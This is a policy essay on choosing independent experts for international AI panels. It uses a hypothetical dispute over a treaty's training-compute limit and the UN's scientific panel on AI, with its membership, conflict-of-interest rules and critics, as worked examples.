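# Choosing Independent Experts for International AI Panels

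## What a technical panel must know, and who knows it

A technical panel is a small group of experts whom governments, a court or a treaty body appoint to answer a technical question. International bodies use such panels in arms control, trade, health and environmental protection, usually because a decision depends on evidence that diplomats and judges cannot assess alone. Many choose members from a roster, a standing list of approved experts, so that they do not have to start looking for candidates during a dispute. A treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI) would need similar panels but would have trouble staffing them. Much of the relevant knowledge belongs to employees of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable at the time, and most of those companies are American or Chinese.

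### A disputed training run

Suppose a treaty forbids using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a single training run, the process in which a model learns from data. State A says that a company in State B exceeded the limit, and State B denies it. The company gives a panel three sets of records: logs of the run (speed, error rate, interruptions, and saved copies of the model), chip records (how many chips the company had, where they were, and which job each was doing), and the finished model's scores on standard tests (benchmarks).

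No meter shows the total, so the panel has to estimate it. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes how the research group Epoch AI does this when a developer discloses nothing. One method starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A cluster of 30,000 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 120 days at full speed. Real clusters never run at full speed, because chips sit idle while waiting for data, other chips or repairs. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a run achieves. This run would be legal at 30% utilisation, with a total of 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, but would be a breach at 40%, with 1.24 × 10²⁶.

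The other main method counts the arithmetic itself. For a standard language model the usual approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. (Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction.) If the company declares one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ and State B is in the clear. With 18 trillion tokens it would not be.

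The panel can check the two calculations against each other. The company's declared figures imply that its chips ran at about 29% of their peak. An engineer who has kept a job running on tens of thousands of chips can judge whether that is plausible for the hardware and model design, but a statistician without that experience has no basis for judging. If the figure seems low, the engineer will also know to check the logs for causes such as a faulty network or weeks of restarts.

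The panel can also estimate a model's training computation by comparing its test scores with those of models whose computation is known, but this is the weakest of the three methods. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, performed comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful pruning and selection of its training data. A high score therefore does not prove that the training run was large. People will also disagree about what to count, such as a failed attempt that the company abandoned after three weeks, or the reinforcement learning that came after the main run. Those who have built these systems know what computation might be missing from the log that a company hands over.

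The panel in this dispute needs five kinds of knowledge. The last column is a rough division that many people do not fit.

| Knowledge | What the panel uses it for | Where most people who have it work |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | Judging whether the logs show one complete and genuine run, and whether the declared utilisation is plausible | Frontier developers |
| Model evaluation | Judging whether the tests brought out the model's full ability, and whether the company tested the same model it trained | Frontier developers, independent evaluators, government institutes, universities |
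| Chips and data centres | Turning chip counts, job schedules and power use into an estimate of computation | Chip makers, cloud companies and frontier developers; public supercomputing centres on a smaller scale |
| Security | Finding out whether anyone altered or withheld records | Governments, security firms, universities |
| Statistics | Putting an error range on the estimate and saying whether the limit falls inside it | Universities and government, in large numbers |

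Experts in statistics and security are easy to find. Experts in evaluation are harder to find, but a panel can recruit them without using company staff, because independent evaluators (organisations outside the frontier developers) also test the developers' models. Some of these evaluators depend on developers for access or money. Experts in large-scale training are the hardest to find outside the companies.

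### Independence, impartiality, expertise and credibility

People who say that a panel should be "independent" often mean four things at once. Independence in the strict sense is freedom from ties, such as a job, shares or government orders, that would let someone else influence an expert's judgement. Impartiality is readiness to decide on the evidence, without favouring a side. Expertise is the knowledge and experience that the question requires. An expert has credibility when the people affected by the panel's finding believe that the expert has the other three qualities, and they can be wrong about this.

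An expert can have any one of these without the rest. In the dispute above:

- A retired economist with a state pension, no shares and no employer is independent. If this person knows nothing about AI and has written for years that State B's companies always cheat, independence is all there is.
- A junior lawyer at the accused company might be perfectly willing to find against it if the evidence went that way. That is impartiality, but the lawyer has a salary at stake, cannot read a training log, and would persuade nobody in State A.
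- The engineer who ran the disputed job has more expertise than anyone alive on the exact question, along with stock options and a strong wish to see the company cleared.
- A famous scientist whom both governments admire has credibility. Suppose the scientist's technical knowledge is fifteen years old, a developer pays for advice that nobody has disclosed, and the scientist made up their mind before the first meeting. The credibility lasts until somebody finds out about the payments.

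Rules on appointment deal mostly with independence, because jobs and shareholdings are easier to document than a closed mind. They usually target conflicts of interest, which are ties that could affect an expert's judgement, or that a reasonable observer would think could affect it. Counting apparent conflicts protects the panel's credibility, but it can exclude people who would have judged fairly. To find conflicts, appointing bodies ask for a declaration of interests, a form on which the expert lists jobs, funding, investments and other ties. Milder remedies than exclusion include recusal, in which the expert withdraws from one question but stays on the panel, and a cooling-off period, a fixed time that must pass after someone leaves an employer before they may judge matters affecting it. Some bodies also set a nationality cap, a limit on how many members may be citizens of one country.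 Secondment, the loan of a staff member by a government or firm, is a common and cheap way to get expertise, but it reintroduces conflicts of interest because the lender often keeps paying the salary.

Both governments have to find the panel credible, because nobody knows when it is appointed which of them will dislike its finding. If the panel finds a breach, State B has to accept that, since State B has authority over the company and the data centre and no international police force will act in its place. A finding of breach that convinces only State A adds little to State A's original accusation. If the panel finds no breach, State A has to accept that, or it will conclude that the treaty hides cheating and license a large run of its own. Credibility depends partly on the group as a whole. Two experts, each trusted by a different government, may be more convincing when they sign the same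 finding than one scrupulous neutral expert whom neither government has heard of.

### How concentrated frontier expertise is

Stanford HAI's AI Index gives the most widely used figures on who builds advanced models. They come from Epoch AI's hand-picked list of "notable" models, chosen for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation. For 2025, the AI Index counts 87 notable models from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two, and two from elsewhere. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, which together make up 42 of the 95.

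By country, the figures are 50 for the United States, 30 for China and five for South Korea, with no other country above one. These come from the PDF of the chapter. Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, but the American share of the two-country total is about 63% in both.

The number of models released is only an indirect measure of expertise. One team can release six models in a year, another can spend the year on one, and a good evaluator may never release any. The list also doesn't include every model. Research that tracks people instead of models finds a smaller imbalance in the same direction.

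*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of American AI researchers' careers, linked publication records to census employment data for 42,000 researchers. It found that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. "Industry" means every employer outside higher education, so the figure somewhat overstates companies' share. The figure also predates the boom that followed ChatGPT and leaves out engineers who have never published. In 2021, the best-paid 1% earned about $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars.

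*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences was a stronger predictor of moving to a top technology firm than of moving to a university post.

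Researchers become harder for outsiders to assess once they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers a year than those who had changed universities, and patenting far more. A treaty secretariat that built its roster from citation counts would tend to miss the people who know most about current training methods, because they now publish much less. About 70% of those who moved to industry stayed there over the following five years. Some of the rest will be back at a university, and their company experience makes them obvious candidates for a panel.

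*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes frontier development as "deeply insular", with so much turnover among technical leaders that every organisation is constantly losing operational understanding. People who leave a developer could serve on a panel, but in such a small field many of them will presumably join another developer, and the experience of those who leave the field altogether will quickly go out of date. *Pathways to AGI* also argues that people in the field share an intellectual tradition. If so, two experts with no employer in common may still have the same blind spots.

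A university post does not show that an expert is independent. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, and noted that many leading authors now combine an academic role with a research position at a major AI lab. In the American payroll data, Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in the years before. That is an undercount because payroll records leave out most consulting fees, which experts should disclose in a declaration of interests.

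### Experts outside the frontier developers

Universities lead if we count papers instead of models. They produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, compared with 12% from government institutions and 11% from industry. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. Some of that fall probably reflects secrecy rather than a loss of ability, since researchers tend to publish less after they join a company. Still, a large body of recent, influential work comes from people who don't work for a frontier developer.

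The papers are also some evidence that American experts would not dominate every panel chosen on merit. Of the 100 most-cited papers, 33 had authors in China in 2021 and 41 did in 2024, while the number with authors in the United States fell from 64 to 46 (a paper with authors in both countries counts for both). Chinese government institutions account for 25% of the country's AI papers. An expert from one of them may have no tie to a company but a direct tie to the state.

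The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, ranks China first, based on more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors, of whom 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, China had 27% and the United States 46%. Peking University now heads the list of institutions, which Google led in 2022. NeurIPS authors are strong researchers, but most have never trained a frontier model, so the ranking is a better guide to the pool of candidates for evaluation and statistics than to candidates with that rarer experience.

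About a quarter of the authors in that sample worked in neither country, and a treaty body would look among them for people whom both rivals might accept. The National University of Singapore ranked 13th and Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, 16th, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped off the list. Relative to population, Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI authors and inventors of any country that Stanford HAI ranks, at about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants each, but the underlying data exclude China. The pool for a panel is still small, with about 10,000 people in Switzerland and 6,600 in Singapore, against 220,500 in the United States. The count also includes anyone with a visible output in AI, even if their work is far removed from large training runs.

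Some experts know both rivals, the United States and China, first-hand. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 leading researchers who had taken their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, 41 of them in companies and 40 as professors, and ten had gone to China. Those who move can take very senior posts. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese firm Tencent (KrASIA, *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*).

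A person with that kind of career could read the records of either country's companies, but either government might not trust them. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the American government. The number of people with such careers may also be shrinking. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 69% of researchers with a Chinese first degree worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* notes that the team behind DeepSeek's January 2025 model had studied entirely in China. For every researcher with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the United States, so a panel would find hardly any Americans with experience of Chinese labs.

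### What outsiders can learn from open models

Outsiders can also study strong models without joining a company. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which people often confuse. Anyone may download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can repeat the work.

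The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date, because the lag grows daily until another open model does better. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

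Other measures give a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private figure probably reflects real ability better. As Raschka notes, labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release, in which case all these figures understate the gap to the companies' in-house models. A dispute about a training limit could easily concern an unreleased model.

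Even so, this makes it easier to find an independent expert for the evaluation seat. A university group can test an open-weight model a few months behind the best public models as often as it likes, alter it and examine its internals, all without a developer's permission. That experience carries over to the closed models a panel would have to judge.

Outside experts can learn little about training from open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. By Stanford HAI's count, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 2025's 95 notable models and made it fully open for four. Experts who download a model's weights can study the finished model, but they learn very little about how many chips the company used to train it or for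 how long.

A few groups outside the frontier developers train models from scratch and publish nearly everything. Lambert lists EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and the Marin project, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Their staff have experience training models, and anyone can check their work. In the dispute between State A and State B, one of them could redo the company's arithmetic and notice a week missing from a log. But they have mostly worked on far smaller models, so they would be less reliable judges of whether 29% utilisation on 30,000 chips is believable.

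## The UN's AI science panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments have already had to choose experts for two international assessments of AI. In February 2026 the United Nations (UN) appointed 40 people to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. For the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023, a chair recruits the writers, and governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts. Both bodies summarise research that others have published, so they need less inside knowledge than a panel on the dispute between State A and State B would. Neither can inspect a company or find that anyone has broken a rule. Their founders still had to decide who nominates and vets candidates, how many may come from one country, and whether employees of AI companies may take part.

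### How the UN rules took shape

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years "in their personal capacity", meaning that they represent neither a government nor an employer. Each year they write one report, which may inform but not prescribe policy, on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military.

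Delegations rewrote the rules on conflicts of interest and membership several times before agreeing. The second revised draft that the UN posted only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. The third, which the UN dates to June 2025, made disclosure compulsory and introduced a nationality cap. The fourth, from July, replaced that cap with a limit on members from the same institution, and the final text includes both the nationality cap and the institutional limit.

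| Version | Disclosure | Cap | Nominations by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision | Encouraged, for "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts | None | Receive due consideration |
| Third revision | Required, for "all conflicts of interest" | Two members per nationality | Receive due consideration |
| Fourth revision | Required, same wording | Two members per affiliation | No mention |
| Resolution 79/325 | Required, same wording | Two members per nationality or affiliation | Receive due consideration |

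The duty to disclose became stricter but arguably narrower. The final text covers interests that "may affect impartiality or independence". This includes actual and potential conflicts, but leaves candidates some room to omit a tie that only looks bad to outsiders.

The resolution also requires donors to the panel to accept that their contributions will be made public, a condition that delegations added in the third revision. Members have to disclose information about themselves only to the UN, which may keep it private. The resolution does not provide for recusal or a cooling-off period, and unlike the EU's rules for its own panel, it does not exclude employees of AI companies.

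Each cap prevents something the other would allow. Ten Americans from ten universities could have joined the panel with only an affiliation cap, and a multinational company could have placed several employees of different nationalities on it with only a nationality cap.

Delegations had other options for handling companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended putting large and small developers on an industry advisory council, with a separate council for civil society. It also suggested allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. This would have given the panel access to companies' knowledge while giving most of their staff no direct role in its conclusions. The adopted resolution allows a company's employee to be a full member with the same say as anyone else.

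### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened applications on 25 September 2025 and closed them on 31 October. Candidates for the unpaid post filled in a form and sent a CV of up to three pages. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and defined the fields broadly to include robotics, drug discovery, online harms and international law.

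More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, and about one in 65 got a place. Three UN bodies reviewed the applicants: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is part of the Secretary-General's own staff. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The review was independent of the candidates and perhaps of their governments, but hardly of the UN. The same three bodies now staff the panel's secretariat.

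Guterres sent his list of 40 to the General Assembly on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted eight days later. In choosing the 40, he had to weigh expertise against gender, geography and levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had put forward. He chose 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regional groups.

### The vote and the objections

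The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote, but this time it asked for one. 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

In the UN's (2026) account of the meeting, the American representative objected to the institution itself. She called the panel and the annual intergovernmental meeting that discusses its reports a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology on which economic and strategic competition will depend. In that account, she did not criticise any of the 40 people or mention how Guterres had chosen them.

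The panel cannot regulate anything, which partly answers this objection. But a government that doesn't want common AI rules has some reason to be wary of a body whose reports are meant to inform talks on such rules, however neutral the authors are. Better vetting would therefore not have changed the United States' position. China's representative, by contrast, accepted the panel and asked it during the debate to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue".

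Ukraine supported the panel, but its representative expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who he said had close links to Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". The only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, whom the UN's *Panel Members* page describes as Managing Director of Human-Centric AI at Sberbank, scientific lead for AI governance at a research institute, and chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine's wording could suggest that he runs the bank, but his title covers only one field within it. Still, a senior employee of a state-owned bank depends on the state for a living, which is a tie in the strict sense of independence. This tie is not evidence about his impartiality, and the UN's rules permit it. They also permit Qinghua Lu to work for Australia's national science agency and Yutaka Matsuo to chair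 the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy.

The Assembly voted on all 40 candidates together, so Ukraine could not vote against just one. A state that objected to a single candidate had to reject the whole list, abstain, or vote yes and complain afterwards. An early draft of the resolution had called for a "closed list". Negotiators dropped the word "closed", but the Assembly still treated the list that way. Mexico's representative regretted that there had been a vote "on the list as a whole".

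Supporters made two different arguments. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, wanted those countries to have a fair say in how the world governs AI. Guterres had similarly called for science that lets all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity. The EU and Britain put more weight on trust. Britain's representative told the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and then to publish those procedures.

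### Counting the members

The panel complies with its nationality cap. China, Germany and the United States have two members each and 34 other countries have one each, for a total of 37 nationalities. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the same countries. The United States and China, which produced most of 2025's notable models, together have four of the 40 seats.

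The picture changes if one counts where people work. The table uses the main post in each member's UN biography.

| Way of counting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 2 | 2 |
| Main workplace in the country | At least 7 | At least 1 |
| Main employer based in the country | At least 11 | At least 1 |

Eight panel members hold posts at universities in the United States. The panel's two American citizens, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, teach at the universities of Minnesota and Colorado. Four citizens of other countries have their main posts at American universities: Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia at Princeton, Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Silvio Savarese, an Italian, is chief scientist of the American software company Salesforce and a professor at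 Stanford. Maria Ressa of the Philippines holds a professorship at Columbia alongside her work as a journalist.

The last row adds people who work for American organisations outside the United States, or whose place of work the UN's list leaves out. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, from Ethiopia, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Joëlle Barral, from France, works for Google DeepMind in Paris, and Maximilian Nickel, from Germany, is a research director at Meta. Tuka Alhanai, from the United Arab Emirates, leads research at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi. The uncertainty for China comes from Haitao Song, whose entry includes work on policy and industry but no employer.

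These appointments break no rules. The limit on affiliation applies to single institutions, and only Princeton and ETH Zurich have reached it. Dieng and Korolova are at Princeton, while Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany both hold professorships at ETH Zurich. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Salesforce have one employee each on the panel and count separately under the cap. Anyone concerned that American technology companies share an interest in how the world regulates AI would count those four members together.

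Counting members by nationality also overstates how much of the panel works in the developing world. Eight members are citizens of African countries, but four of them are professors in Luxembourg, the United States, Switzerland and Canada. Their citizenship is still relevant, because people who grew up in a country often know its problems better than any visitor. Tegawendé Bissyandé, who teaches in Luxembourg, also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a scientist who depends on a foreign university for a salary, or on a foreign government for a visa, has ties that the nationality cap does not account for.

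A cap by workplace would have its own drawback. If the UN had allowed only two members who work in the United States, at least five of the seven who do would have lost their seats, most likely the citizens of Senegal, Latvia, Iran, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Italy. A small country's leading AI researcher often works abroad because the laboratories are there. The UN could have found candidates at home in some of these countries, though perhaps not with the same expertise. An AI treaty could require panel members to declare their nationality, workplace and employer, and let the appointing body consider all three together without setting a limit for each.

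### Company employees and missing developers

Most members are academics, with 27 holding their main post at a university or research institute. That count includes Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico, whose biography describes his research but doesn't name an employer. Three others lead work at public research organisations. Bilal Mateen of Pakistan is chief AI officer at PATH, a health organisation, and Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler. Song's main post is hard to classify.

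The remaining seven work mainly for companies. Four work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The others are Neznamov at Sberbank; Román Orús of Spain, who co-founded Multiverse Computing; and Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde, chief executive of CoastGIS. Several of the academics also have business interests. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa and Piotr Sankowski of Poland each co-founded a company, and Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm.

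No member's biography lists a post at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. OpenAI released more notable models in 2025 than anyone else, yet its nearest link to the panel is through Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. A few years earlier, the UN did choose someone from OpenAI for the temporary group whose advice led to the present panel. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer.

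Alibaba has a different kind of indirect link through Jian Wang, who founded its cloud computing arm, Alibaba Cloud. He has directed Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, since July 2023, and his biography mentions no current role at Alibaba. Someone who founded part of a company may still hold shares in it or may have sold them all years ago. A published declaration would settle this for him and for every other member who has worked in industry.

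The company employees may also know less about frontier AI than their employers' names suggest. Barral leads research and healthcare innovation, Tadesse's laboratory works on social and environmental problems, and Nickel studies the alignment and democratic governance of advanced models, all of which are useful for a broad report on AI and society. But none of the 40 biographies mentions running a training job on tens of thousands of chips. Leslie Teo of Singapore comes closest. He leads SEA-LION, a large open-source language model for Southeast Asia. The UN therefore accepted the conflicts of interest that come with company employees without gaining much of the expertise in large-scale training that is hard to find outside companies.

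### Who writes the panel's own rules

Tony Oweke negotiated the resolution for a bloc of 134 developing countries and later joined an American think tank. His June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes what the negotiators left unsettled. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative oversight and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke doubts that it can be, because four members have their main jobs at American ones.

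Oweke writes that states could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not establish how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The UN's scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity each have a plenary, an assembly of all their member states, which adopts rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, but the AI panel has no plenary. Guterres told the panel's members at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, that they would establish their own working methods (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

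The UN AI panel's control over its own work protects it from governments. Governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report line by line, but the UN has no right to review or approve the AI panel's findings. This control also means that members with conflicts of interest help to write the rules on conflicts of interest. Many professional bodies work the same way, but they usually publish their rules, so outsiders can criticise them.

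According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, member states did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the UN panel's secretariat, because UN agencies with AI programmes compete for mandates and donors. They preferred to spread the work across a group of agencies. The office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The UN describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and says it does not direct the scientific work.

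The panel had to settle its methods quickly because its first report was due in July. The co-chairs described those methods on 19 June at the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). They were Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both elected by the members. Members ranked the seven working groups and joined those where they thought they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

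That is a lot of unpaid work. In effect, the members' employers pay for it, much as they would under secondment, though the arrangement isn't called that. A professor whose university counts public service as part of the job can spare the time, and so can an employee whose company sees some value in having a colleague on the panel. A self-employed engineer who has recently left a frontier developer might know more about training AI models than either of them, but could find it much harder to make the time.

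### Disclosure without publication

The EU's representative asked the co-chairs how they managed conflicts of interest when so many members had ties to large technology companies, AI laboratories or state research bodies. The representative also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal discussions.

Ressa distinguished interest from interference in her reply. She said it was natural and healthy for governments and companies to watch the panel. To guard against interference, she said, the panel had continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, defined roles for support staff, and strict limits on who could see documents or attend meetings. Members who worried about undue influence raised it with one another. These are real precautions, but they deal mainly with outside pressure. The EU had also asked about the panel's own members, and on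 that point her answer relied on their openness with each other and their promise to serve in a personal capacity. She did not mention in this exchange any rule on when a member must withdraw from a topic.

The panel's internal openness could make recusal harder. To avoid working in isolation, members agreed that everyone could read every group's drafts and attend every group's meetings. A company employee who recused themselves from a chapter about the company's products could still follow the discussion and comment on it. The panel would need a specific exception to prevent this, whatever its general rule on confidentiality.

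Bengio explained that, at the end of drafting, each member could approve the text or record an objection, which the report would print. No member could veto the majority's view, and nobody formally objected. Ressa said that agreement among 40 people pushes a report towards the centre, so governments should read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Reporting only what every member accepts can work for a general assessment, but a panel that did so on a disputed training run might say nothing about the question that mattered most.

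The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. According to a UN transcript, Ressa told journalists at the launch that the panel's members had written the report in about a month and a half.

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) accept that members serve in a personal capacity and that the panel's report names its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But they found no amounts, no conditions attached to the money, and no declarations of interest from individual members. They stress that these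 gaps do not prove that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that readers have to take its independence on trust, when international bodies on medicines, health and climate all have an established system for handling members' declarations, whether public or confidential.

Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism comes partly from someone who wanted the panel to exist. The article discloses this, and its publisher discloses that it has taken grants from the Omidyar Network. Readers can therefore take both ties into account, and Tucker and colleagues want the panel to let its readers do roughly the same.

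Tucker and colleagues also criticise the report's evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, because the resolution tells the panel to synthesise existing research, the panel has no laboratory, and companies know most about their newest models. Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive when they ask the panel to explain how it corrects for the source of its evidence. Even a panel of entirely independent experts would have the same problem if the company under examination supplied all the data.

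They also object to the choice of topics. They think the report gives more room to catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems than to the everyday harms of existing ones, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they say they don't doubt these members' integrity. The members may have given those risks more space because the evidence warranted it, but a reader can't tell without an account of how the panel ranked its topics.

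Tucker and colleagues make five proposals:

- The panel should publish its method for assessing evidence, setting priorities and deciding when members disagree.
- It should publish summaries of its meetings and its responses to outside comments.
- Where members disagree, the report should set out the competing views and how strong the evidence is for each.
- The panel should publish every member's declaration and full details of its funding, and a standing committee should enforce rules on recusal.
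- States should pay into a common fund instead of sponsoring particular work, and the UN should separate the secretariat from the scientific work.

They assign the first three to the panel itself and the last two to member states and the UN secretariat. Publishing members' declarations of interests would probably be the easiest improvement, since members have already had to write them. On 21 September 2026, the UN's page of members still had only short biographies.

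Four days later, Nafeez Ahmed reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, identifies the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That acknowledgement would matter because the UN had until then presented disclosure as a safeguard without saying what the disclosures revealed. It would not show that any member had slanted a finding. Money that reaches an expert's institution from an investor in a developer is a weaker tie than a salary from the developer, but a reasonable observer might well want to know about it. The resolution's rule on public donations would not reveal such a tie, because it covers gifts to the panel and not grants to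 the organisations where members work.

The policy writer Peter Kahl views the UN's vetting more favorably. In *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), he reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal, and he presents this as an example of good practice. If he is right, the UN's system is better than its critics could see in July, and some members may have agreed to stay out of certain questions. A government reading the report would want to know which ones.

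### The International AI Safety Report

For the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an expert advisory panel. The representatives commented on drafts, but the writers kept full discretion over the content. Kahl notes that the chair, Bengio, rather than governments, had the power to choose the writers and senior advisers, along with authority over the report's scope.

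A chair who recruits writers directly can look for the exact knowledge a chapter needs, without balancing nationalities or waiting for a vote. The chair can also replace a topic quickly. At a public session on 20 February 2026, after the second edition had come out, the moderator asked Bengio what had changed in a year. He pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents that can act on their own for extended periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

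The safety report's credibility depends a great deal on its chair. A government that distrusts some of the UN panel's 40 members can point to others it prefers. If it distrusts the safety report's chair, it has reason to distrust every appointment the chair made, and its own nominee can only comment. The UN panel's co-chairs have much less power because the members elect them and they do not choose their colleagues.

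The United States nominated an adviser for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when that edition appeared in February 2026. The same month, the United States voted against the UN panel. The country where most frontier developers are based had thus rejected two bodies that chose their experts in different ways. The most natural explanation is that American policy had turned against international assessments of AI in general, in which case different selection rules would not have changed the outcome. A treaty that the United States had signed would at least begin with its agreement.

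The UN panel's members are volunteers, while the safety report has had paid staff. Kahl writes that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, to employ researchers and writers for the report. Paid staff can do more than professors can in their spare hours, but in this case a single government paid for them.

### One scientist, several roles

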